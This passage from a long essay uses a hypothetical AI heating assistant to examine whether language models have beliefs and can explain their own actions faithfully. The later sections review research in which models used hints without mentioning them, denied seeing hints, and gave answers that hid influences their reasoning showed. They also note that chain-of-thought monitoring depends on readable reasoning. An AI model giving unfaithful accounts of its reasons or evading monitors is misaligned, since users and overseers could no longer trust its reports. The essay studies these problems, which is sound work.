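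The heating assistant faces the same problem with the shivering resident. It may be right that she is cold, but that doesn't give it permission to override what she said and spend her money. It also needs to know her individual preferences. *ProAgent* (2025) reports that its system, which uses sensors to decide when to help, made some false detections because users' preferences differed, and that profiles inferred from their feedback corrected some of these.

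Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, tested assistants on 143 tasks with a simulated phone user who could accept or reject each proposal. The user accepted 78% of the proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the model's success varied between attempts. It completed 42% of the tasks on average, 61% at least once in four attempts and only 18% in all four. With an independent 42% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have completed about 89% at least once and 3% every time. Its success therefore depended partly on the task: it did some reliably and hardly ever completed others.

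Knowing what needs doing is also different from doing it. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models access to the email, chats and documents of simulated employees, and left them to find and complete 120 tasks. Scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. Weaker models mostly failed to find the tasks, while the strongest found them but made mistakes carrying them out. However, the tasks were often requests that a colleague had already written down, and these are easier to notice than a need nobody has stated. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether a model notices what a user leaves unsaid, attributes one of the shortfalls it found to "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling". An assistant that says nothing about the broken boiler may therefore be able to work out that the resident would want to know.

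### When the wording changes the behaviour

Even an assistant that passes all these tests might respond differently if someone rephrased them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider such instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. If "walk, back at five" leads the assistant to heat the house but "home from my walk at 5" doesn't, it is hard to say that it acts on a belief about when she will be cold. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would predict the same behaviour in both cases, and would be wrong in one. The problem is as serious for those who think beliefs are inner representations, because a representation that guides behaviour only under certain wordings hardly plays the role of a belief.

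Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we treat a chatbot as playing a role. We can use words like "believes" and "wants" for the character, as we do for people in a novel, without supposing that the system itself has beliefs. This makes instability less puzzling, since a change in the prompt can change the character. It also explains some odd statements. Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices. Although it had no body, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which fits the role of a shopkeeper.

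Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two other responses. One is to accept the instability but treat each conversation as a separate agent. A model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would then be two agents, and the chess player would want to win and have no interest in poetry. This works best if behaviour is coherent within a conversation and varies only between conversations. If we invented a new agent every time a different wording produced a different result, we would be choosing beliefs to fit what had already happened, as with Dennett's lectern. The approach is also awkward for the heating assistant, because if the software starts a new session to answer the resident's question, the agent that explains the heating is not the one that turned it on.

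The other response is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and that its statements vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. This could explain why the assistant says "I wanted you to be warm" to a resident who sounds grateful and "electricity was cheap" to one who sounds worried about the bill. It doesn't explain why rewording a calendar entry would change the heating, since a cold house wouldn't please the resident. Pleasing the user is also such a vague aim that we could fit it to almost any answer afterwards, unless we say in advance what would please her.

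Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models are across prompts. For the heating assistant, the developer could write each of twenty plans in ten different ways and record when the heating comes on. If the start time varies by two hours between plans but only five minutes between wordings of the same plan, the assistant is responding to what the entries mean. If the two differences are about the same size, appealing to separate agents or a hidden aim would do little to support the claim that it has beliefs about her plans.

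### Agents that plan over many steps

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence for stable aims. They can take a request for a new feature, break it into smaller goals, edit several files, run tests and change their plan when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is natural to explain this behavior by saying the agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow its current plan. But they give three reasons for caution.

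One objection is that a user sets the agent's goals, so the desires we attribute to it may only repeat its instructions. I think this objection is weak. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it. On List's account, an agent controls its actions if its own beliefs and aims make the difference to what it does, and an aim can make that difference wherever it came from. Unprompted help also weakens the objection. The resident never asked for heat at four, so we can predict more of what the agent does by attributing to it a wish to keep her comfortable than by relying on her instructions.

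Goldstein and Levinstein also say that current agents keep no memory between sessions. That is no longer true of all agents. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions systems that keep what they learn for a single user's account, and Chen and colleagues designed their agent to recognise a task it had listed before, although their tests started each day from an empty list. Such memories are mostly stored text, so the objection now depends on whether this text reliably guides what the agent does later.

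*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a user taking a language class who tells an assistant on the first day always to get her confirmation before adding a review session or a reminder, and repeats this on the third day. An assistant that booked the right session without asking would still have ignored her request. In the accompanying tests, Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65.1 for completing tasks, but it scored only about 52% on both the timing of its actions and a measure of trust. All the other models scored below 20% on timing. Evidently, having a memory is not enough for an agent to act on it at the right moment.

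The remaining reason for caution is that an agent's behaviour has several sources: the text it first learned from, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by Raphaël Millière that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The heating assistant's developer may have told it to save energy, while the resident told it to keep her warm. People have conflicting desires too, so conflict alone doesn't show that the assistant has no desires. But if it has them, its choices should fit some consistent way of weighing them. It might, for example, turn the heating on when the house is at 15 °C and electricity costs 30p a unit, but leave it off under a differently worded prompt when the same house is at 12 °C and electricity costs 20p. If nothing else has changed, no fixed trade-off between warmth and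 money explains both choices, but a set of tendencies that depend on the prompt would.

### Mindless machine, role player or minimal agent

Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares three general views of such systems. On the mindless machine view, it is false and inappropriate to say that a language model believes anything. One common argument is that we can fully explain the model as a program that predicts the next token. Shevlin replies, much as Dennett did about the Martians, that a complete explanation at one level doesn't exclude explanations at others. For example, describing the nerves with which people sense temperature doesn't show that nobody feels cold.

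He does accept that the mechanism matters for some mental states. Nausea is a "deep" state, tied to particular bodily processes, so a machine is unlikely to have it. Belief and desire are relatively "shallow", because we usually attribute them based on what someone tends to do. The assistant is therefore more likely to believe that the resident is cold than to feel sorry for her.

The role-play view denies that the model really has beliefs but allows us to talk as if it did. Shevlin doubts that people can remember this is only a way of talking when they use products designed to seem human. He also points out that we can normally explain a character's behaviour by the intentions of an actor or author. If nobody is playing the part, we need another explanation of why treating the model as a character predicts its behaviour so well. A defender can say that the model stitches together patterns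 from human writing, as in the Surrealist game where each player adds to a text after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models that drifted from one voice to another, but less so for assistants that keep a consistent personality, take in new information and use tools. To play a considerate assistant convincingly for a whole winter, a system has to keep track of where the resident is. That supports attributing something like beliefs to the system, but it is weaker evidence that the system wants the resident to be warm.

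Shevlin's third view is that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Some theories of belief would exclude them. On one that he cites, evidence against a belief makes the believer uncomfortable, which is unlikely to happen in a language model. He replies that whether language models count as having beliefs depends on what we are trying to explain. Vertebrate eyes and insect eyes use different kinds of light-sensitive cell, and a general theory of vision has to cover both. Similarly, human beliefs and some states of language models may both belong to a broader kind.

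He also proposes that belief comes in degrees, along several dimensions. These might include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't connect this with the rest of what they think, for example by working out who did it and why. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

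The copying assistant has no state that scores on any of these dimensions. The correlating assistant responds to some evidence but can't do much else with it. The modelling assistant's state for the resident being cold changes when she takes a taxi, and it combines with news of the broken boiler to produce a warning, but the state carries no emotion. Stability under rewording could be a further dimension, as an assistant might respond well when the resident takes a taxi but badly when a calendar entry is rephrased. Shevlin offers no rule for combining such scores into a verdict, and he sets aside whether the states are really about anything.

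## What it takes to know why one acts

The resident asked about one act on one afternoon, and the assistant answered, "You come back cold from your walk." Philosophers have worked out in some detail what a person must know to answer such a question correctly. Psychologists have found that people often lack this knowledge and answer anyway, so we should be careful not to demand more self-knowledge from a machine than people have.

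### Causes, justifications and operative reasons

When the resident asks why the heating is on, she may want to know the cause, which could be a cheap tariff or a software fault. She may want a justification, something that makes heating the house sensible whether or not the assistant took it into account. Or she may want the operative reason, the consideration the assistant acted on. If the assistant turned the heating on because the tariff was cheap, the fact that she comes home cold justifies the heating but played no part in the assistant's decision.

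*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) opens with a 1963 paper in which the American philosopher Donald Davidson explains how a justification for an action differs from the reason someone acts on. On his account, someone has a reason to do something if she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing fancy. A man who wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help has a reason to exercise, but he may exercise only because he hopes to meet a neighbour at the gym.

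Davidson asked what must be true for us to say "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight", and not just "he exercised, and he wanted to lose weight". His answer is that the desire, together with the belief that exercise would help, must have caused him to exercise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argues that we have many reasons for acting as we do but act on only one of them, and only causation can explain what sets that one apart. Sometimes, though, an action has more than one operative reason. An assistant might heat the house only when the resident will be cold and electricity is cheap, and then its sentence about the walk would give half the answer.

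A reason explains an act only under certain descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. Wanting the light on was his reason for flipping the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler. Likewise, an AI assistant that warms the house may also wake the cat on the radiator without having any reason for waking it.

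A false belief can explain an act. On the day of the taxi, the assistant's belief that the resident would be cold explains why it ran the heating, although she was warm and nothing justified the expense. For Davidson, such an explanation shows only that there was something to be said for the act from the agent's point of view.

Many of Davidson's contemporaries denied that reasons could be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause. One of their arguments was that a reason explains an act by redescribing it. When we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn, his movement makes sense. Davidson replies that the driver could have had a reason to signal but raised his arm for some other reason. He adds that we often redescribe an event by giving its cause, as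 when we call an injury a burn.

Another argument against treating reasons as causes was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects wanting to signal with raising an arm. But we can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson thinks some law must cover each case, though it may describe the events in physical terms that don't mention reasons. So the assistant's belief that the resident will be cold could be the reason it acts, even if the only exact laws that apply to that belief are about voltages.

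A desire and belief can cause what someone does without being the reason he does it. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall and would have been a reason for it, but he didn't drop the man for that reason. The same could happen if the assistant's state representing that she is cold triggered a software error, and the program restarted with the heating on. Davidson despaired of spelling out in general how a reason has to cause an act for someone to act for that reason.

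### Anscombe's shopping list

*Reasons for Action* (2011) objects that Davidson's answer makes it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had started from the agent's point of view in *Intention* (1957), where an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Someone can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that", but not by saying "No particular reason", which accepts that there could have been a reason.

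When asked why they did something, people sometimes give a cause rather than a reason. A woman who has knocked a cup off the table may explain that she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. She didn't need to study her own behaviour to know this, but the face was not her reason for knocking the cup off. Immediate knowledge of what caused one's behaviour is therefore not enough to count as knowledge of a reason.

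Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. Someone filling a kettle doesn't watch her hands and infer that she is making tea. To show how this differs from ordinary factual knowledge, Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. But if the man's own list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it.

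An assistant that explains itself by reading its log is like the detective. If the log contains "heating on, tariff low" and the tariff was high, the log is wrong. An assistant that planned to have the house warm by five is more like the shopper. If the boiler doesn't light, the plan isn't wrong, and the assistant should try something else.

Davidson doubted that people always know what they are intentionally doing. A man who presses hard with his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he at least knows what he is trying to do.

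But people can know their aim and still be wrong about their motive. In another of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles. She wants to save him from pain, and she also wants him out of the way. She knows she has both motives but may be wrong about which one made her do it, especially since one is more flattering. Davidson regards such mistakes as exceptions. He thinks people usually know their reasons without evidence, and that it generally makes no sense to ask how they know.

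### Moran on speaking for oneself

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes finding out what one thinks from making up one's mind. If someone asks whether you think it will snow, you consider the clouds and the forecast rather than your own psychology. Your answer tells them what you believe because you have just decided what to believe.

A woman's therapist might convince her, based on her behavior, that she believes her brother betrayed her. But when she thinks about her brother, she finds no reason to believe he did. She can report the belief as an observer could, but she can't affirm it as her own view. Moran thinks she lacks the kind of self-knowledge people normally have, even if her report is accurate.

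On this view, stating a reason is a commitment as well as a report. If the resident says she turned the heating down to save money, she implies that the saving is worth a cooler room. If she then learns that electricity is free that evening, we expect her to turn the heating back up, give another reason or admit that money wasn't the real reason. Dennett observes that, similarly, once someone who keeps her word has said exactly what she wants, she acquires an interest in getting exactly that, even if she would have been happy with less before she spoke.

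But a commitment is poor evidence about the past. The resident could sincerely commit herself to saving money even if she had turned the heating down an hour earlier because she was annoyed with her husband. Moran's account therefore works best for what someone now believes or intends, and helps less with why the heating came on at four.

### Interpreting oneself

Other philosophers think people mostly infer their own reasons. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that we learn about ourselves in much the same way as we learn about other people, though with more evidence because we are always there. For Ryle, "he boasted from vanity" means that the man boasted on meeting a stranger, and that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he gets the chance. He could notice this pattern himself, but his friends may well notice it first. Davidson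 mentions the objection that a man may boast from vanity just once, in which case there would be no pattern to notice, only his wish for admiration and his belief that boasting would win it.

Peter Carruthers developed a more detailed version in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people understand themselves with the same mental faculty they use to understand others, and that this faculty receives only sensory information. That includes inner speech, images and bodily feelings, so people have evidence about themselves that others lack. But a decision is not a sensation, so people have to infer what they have decided. If the words "I'd better put the heating on" run through the resident's head, she infers from them that she has decided to do it, so quickly that she doesn't notice making the inference.

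We can also take Dennett's intentional stance towards ourselves, by asking what a rational agent with our history would have wanted in our situation. This often gives the right answer, because people often act rationally. But Dennett accepts that closer study can reveal the cause of a particular act, so the answer can also be wrong.

These accounts suggest that an observer with the same evidence should identify a person's reasons correctly about as often as the person does, which psychologists can test. None of them implies that people are usually wrong about their own reasons.

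### Four pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

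In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", before naming things like a detergent. The pairs raised the proportion of students who gave a related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it, rather than by mentioning the word pairs. People also made the opposite mistake. When readers were given a scene from a novel, 86% of those whose version included a passage about a baby's messy crib believed that it had increased the scene's emotional impact, but other readers found the scene equally moving without it.

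Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by looking back at their own thinking. Someone asked why she enjoyed a party says that she liked the people, after at most a quick check that her worst enemies weren't there.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by comparing participants with observers. The participants read a job applicant's file and judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then estimated how much each fact had influenced each judgment. The observers never saw the file and guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

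| Judgment | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but observers' guesses were even closer, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report counts only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

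This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation compares group averages for just five facts, and with five points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. Critics later argued that the statistical tests were inappropriate, and their reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

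Nisbett and Wilson mention several other limitations. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nobody warned the participants to pay attention to their own thinking, so the results don't show that people could never report it.

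*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers have misunderstood the stockings study because they confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and that the last one seemed finest, without knowing that its position made it seem so. Davidson's distinction also allows for this, since her operative reason could have been her false belief that the last pair had the finest knit, a belief caused by its position. Or she may have picked the pair first and thought of the knit only when the interviewer asked. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

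This defence of introspection may be right, but it wouldn't help the resident much. If the assistant held its belief about her walk only because of the low tariff, she would want to know about the tariff.

### Faces people had not chosen

The stockings study also can't show which individual shoppers were wrong, since some would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but that nobody was continuing its research programme. Hall, Johansson and colleagues had designed a method that can identify which individuals are wrong.

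Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% in total, counting those they mentioned only afterwards. They missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones.

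Most of them then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people named features that only the substituted face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the original. A few explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

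Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but been afraid to mention it. A more serious difficulty is that the swap creates a false memory of the choice. Someone who holds a photograph and believes she chose it will look at it for reasons. The experiment therefore shows how easily people invent reasons when they are mistaken about what they did, but not how often they invent them when they aren't. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations of real choices are often invented too, since raters found them so similar to explanations of swapped ones. But the similarity doesn't establish this, because an invented explanation can resemble an accurate one.

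People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants rejected an outcome they had wanted, with great confidence, because they had reached it through the wrong action. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly by the movement they had made, as an interpretive account would predict.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

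In some patients with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Each half then receives only what appears on the opposite side of the patient's view, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, known as P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When he chose related pictures from a set, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

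The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had seen the claw and the shovel but not the snow, and it connected the claw with the shovel. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, Gazzaniga attributes this to an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex that tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons.

This is an especially clear case of confabulation, because the researchers knew what had made the left hand move and knew that the speaking half of the brain had no access to that cause. But the evidence comes from very few people, whose epilepsy and surgery had made their brains unusual. It shows what a speaker may do when the relevant information is missing, not how often it is missing in people with intact brains.

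A heating assistant could easily be in the patient's position. If the software starts a new session when the resident asks her question, and passes on only the calendar and the fact that the heating is on, the model that answers has no record of why the heating came on. The calendar lists a walk and the house is warm, so the model connects the two. Calling this confabulation assumes that a model can be sincere, but even without that assumption, the model needn't be trying to deceive her.

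### What people report well

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are paying attention to and what they currently feel, and that they know more than any observer about their own emotions and plans. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim can say exactly why she dislikes him. People also give accurate reasons when they follow rules they have learned. A mechanic can explain fairly well why he blames the ignition instead of the carburettor, although this may only show that he remembers what he was taught.

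Timing matters too. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can give accurate reports if they say what they are thinking while working on a problem, because they only have to put into words what they are already attending to. Later explanations depend more on memory and guesswork. If the resident tells her husband on Monday that she will put the heating on at four because their daughter is coming home from football, he has much better evidence of her reason than if he asks her on Wednesday.

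### Four standards for an explanation

These accounts and experiments suggest four standards for an explanation of one's own behaviour. We can make each standard stronger than the last by having it include all the earlier ones.

| Standard | What the explanation must do | "You come back cold from your walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Name what determined the behaviour | The heating would have stayed off if she had been going to come back warm |
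| Introspective | Come from the state it describes | The state that led to the command also produces the sentence |
| Privileged | Draw on access that an observer lacks | The assistant gives the right reason more often than someone who sees the same calendar, forecast and prices |
| Binding | Commit the speaker in what it does next | It leaves the heating off when she takes a taxi, or explains what else mattered |

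The assistant that looks up its log can give a faithful explanation, but not an introspective one. That would require the right connection between its internal state representing that she is cold and what it later says, so that if the state had been different, the explanation would have been different too.

An introspective explanation may still be no better than an observer's guess. On a frosty Tuesday when electricity is expensive, the resident's brother can also work out that the assistant turned on the heating because of her walk. The comparison is more useful on days when several reasons are plausible, such as a frosty Tuesday when electricity is cheap. If the brother names the right reason on 70 out of 100 such days and the assistant on 95, the assistant probably has access to its reasons that he lacks. If it is right on only 72, there is little reason to think so. The observer shouldn't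 be an engineer who reads every activation, because hardly any system could know more about itself than she does. It would be equally unfair to compare the resident's self-knowledge with what a neuroscientist could learn from a perfect brain scanner.

Better information alone doesn't make an explanation privileged in this sense. An assistant with a secret log would always explain its actions better than the brother could, just as someone with a private diary would explain hers better than her friends could. Nisbett and Wilson similarly think that people can occasionally explain themselves better than an observer could, but only because they know private facts, such as how they have reacted in the past, not because they can watch their own thinking.

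A binding explanation has consequences that the resident can check. If the assistant says it heated the house because she would be cold, and she replies that she likes to come back to a cool house, it should stop. If it keeps heating it every Tuesday and giving the same reason, it isn't treating what it says as a reason. But consistency afterwards doesn't show that the explanation was true. Vogel and colleagues found that participants' mistaken rejections also changed their later preferences. An assistant could invent the reason about her walk, store it as a note and act on it consistently for the rest of the winter.

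People often fail to meet even the weakest of these standards. Some of the shoppers failed to name what determined their choice, and so did the people who praised features of a face they had rejected. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, people were accurate about their judgments of intelligence but no more accurate than observers, so the result gave no evidence of privileged access. How often people's explanations are introspective is harder to tell, because we can't trace a sentence back through a living brain in enough detail. People also break the commitments they make when they state their reasons, but they usually accept that others may criticise them for it. The next two sections apply the weaker standards to language models, whose inner states researchers can change directly.

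### Reasons or only causes

All four standards are easier to state for causes than for reasons. Davidson holds that an operative reason consists of a belief and a pro attitude, such as a desire. A thermostat turns on the boiler because the room is cold, but this explanation gives only a cause, unless Dennett is right that the thermostat has very simple beliefs and desires. People who deny that the heating assistant understands anything can say the same of it. If it has no beliefs about the resident, it had no reason for heating her house, so it cannot know what its reason was.

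Those who deny that the assistant understands what it does disagree about what it lacks. For Searle, the state behind the command isn't a belief that she will be cold, because handling symbols doesn't give them meaning. Haugeland and the enactivists would say that the assistant has no pro attitude, because nothing matters to it. Both sides could accept that one of its states caused both the heating and the sentence about her walk, and even that the assistant reports this cause more accurately than any observer could. They would compare the sentence to the woman's remark about the face at the window, although that woman understood what she was saying. They would also deny that the assistant can commit itself to anything, even though engineers could make its later behaviour fit its words.

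Dennett would attribute reasons to the assistant if that reliably predicts its behaviour, and a functionalist would if its states function as a belief and a desire. So an assistant can know the cause of its act without understanding the resident's need, but it can't know its reason for the act unless it has beliefs and desires. An engineer could establish that a certain state both turned on the heating and produced the explanation. Whether that state was the assistant's reason depends on whether it was a belief about the resident, and the rival theories of understanding disagree about that.

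## Whether models' explanations match their behaviour

When the resident asks why the heating is on, she has nothing to compare the answer with. Suppose the developer tests the assistant over 200 evenings to provide a comparison. In an ordinary winter, cold evenings may also be the expensive ones, so he sets the forecast and the tariff independently, with 50 evenings for each combination. Whenever the heating comes on, the assistant gives the same explanation, that the resident will be cold. The table shows how often it heated the house.

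| | Cheap electricity | Expensive electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Cold evening | 48 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Mild evening | 45 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The assistant heated the house on 93 of the 100 cheap evenings and 10 of the 100 expensive ones, a difference of 83 percentage points. It heated on 54 cold evenings and 49 mild ones, a difference of 5 points. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the cold may have made no difference. The explanation is unfaithful because it cites the cold, which hardly mattered, and omits the price, which nearly always decided the outcome.

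If the assistant had heated on only 4 of the mild, cheap evenings, the price would have changed the heating rate by 42 points and the cold would have changed it by 46. The heating would then have depended on both, and the explanation would have been incomplete rather than wrong.

### Changing one factor

Researchers generally test an explanation by working out what it implies about a slightly different case, called a counterfactual, then creating that case and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings failed a similar test, since moving the pairs around changed their choices.

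Suppose x is everything the assistant receives on a cold evening and f(x) is its command. If p changes only the price, and her being cold is the whole reason for the heating, then

f(p(x)) = f(x).

If only the weather changes, so that she comes home warm, the command should change from "on" to "off". The assistant usually breaks both rules.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use relations like these to define a faithful self-description as one that agrees with what the model does across a set of related inputs. A single answer can't show whether a description is faithful. They also point out that developers can remove a mismatch by training the model to change either its description or its behaviour. The heating assistant's developer could train it to say that electricity was cheap, or to heat the house only when the resident will be cold.

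### Hints that go unmentioned

Early tests of this kind used multiple-choice questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers ask a model a question and note its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether it mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through the problem before answering. Less conspicuous hints put the answer in the question's metadata or mark it with black squares.

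In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biases in a prompt could change models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often failed to mention hints they had used, acknowledging some kinds as little as 25% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint but had demonstrably used one.

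Zaman and Srivastava argue that such tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's answer depends on a vast number of calculations, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. In their own version of the test, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Over 16 attempts, one of them, a Gemma model, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped with the other kinds of hint.

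The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts, independently each time, would also reach 90% in 16 attempts, and the resident gets only one explanation. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is still a good one, since the hint tests check whether an explanation omits something that mattered, not whether the things it mentions mattered. In the 200-evening test, the assistant's explanation omits something that mattered and mentions something that didn't, so we can't excuse it by saying that it had to be short.

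### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

A chain of thought is a self-report that can influence the action it describes, unlike a later answer to "why did you do that?". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into her reasoning. If the heating assistant writes "she'll be cold, so I should start at four", those words become part of its input and can help cause the command. The explanation it gives the resident at five comes too late to have affected that command.

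Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer by altering the chain. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that hadn't mentioned a hint in the prompt and replaced each one with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many of their tests, and 60% of the time in one, so a chain of thought can affect the answer even if it omits the hint.

They also found that a hint can act through a chain of thought that never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests this could happen through a slight bias that builds up as the reasoning goes on. Similarly, a low tariff might lead the heating assistant to write that the radiators are slow and should start early, which it wouldn't have written when the tariff was high. A reader would not learn that the price had mattered, even if every sentence in the reasoning were true.

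Many reasoning models produce a chain of thought and a separate answer for the user. Young compared the two in 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint. He examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. Both did in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%.

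The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used such words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B used them in its chain of thought but not its answer in only 19.6% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged hints in 97.8% of its chains of thought and 3.0% of its answers. The models in Young's study most often acknowledged a hint in both the chain of thought and the answer when they followed a professor's opinion, doing so 58.8% of the time.

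These figures suggest that someone who reads only the answer will often miss an influence that the chain of thought mentions. They don't show that the models were hiding anything. Young searched for words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a model might use for other reasons, and which are more likely to appear in a chain of thought because it is usually much longer than an answer. Some of the wrong answers might also have occurred without the hint.

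*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models admit that text inserted into their reasoning influenced their answers. The inserted text tells a model to leave out something it would normally include, such as Einstein, and gives a reason. The reason is either plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, or extreme, such as a hatred of humans. Because the researchers planted the reason, they know what a faithful explanation should mention. As the title indicates, the planted reasoning affected what the models wrote, but the models didn't say so.

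Developers also monitor chains of thought for bad behaviour, which works only if the text reveals the behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Carrying the one

In some cases researchers can compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used several routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

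Anthropic suggests that this happens because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of calculating them. The heating assistant's remark about the walk could have a similar origin.

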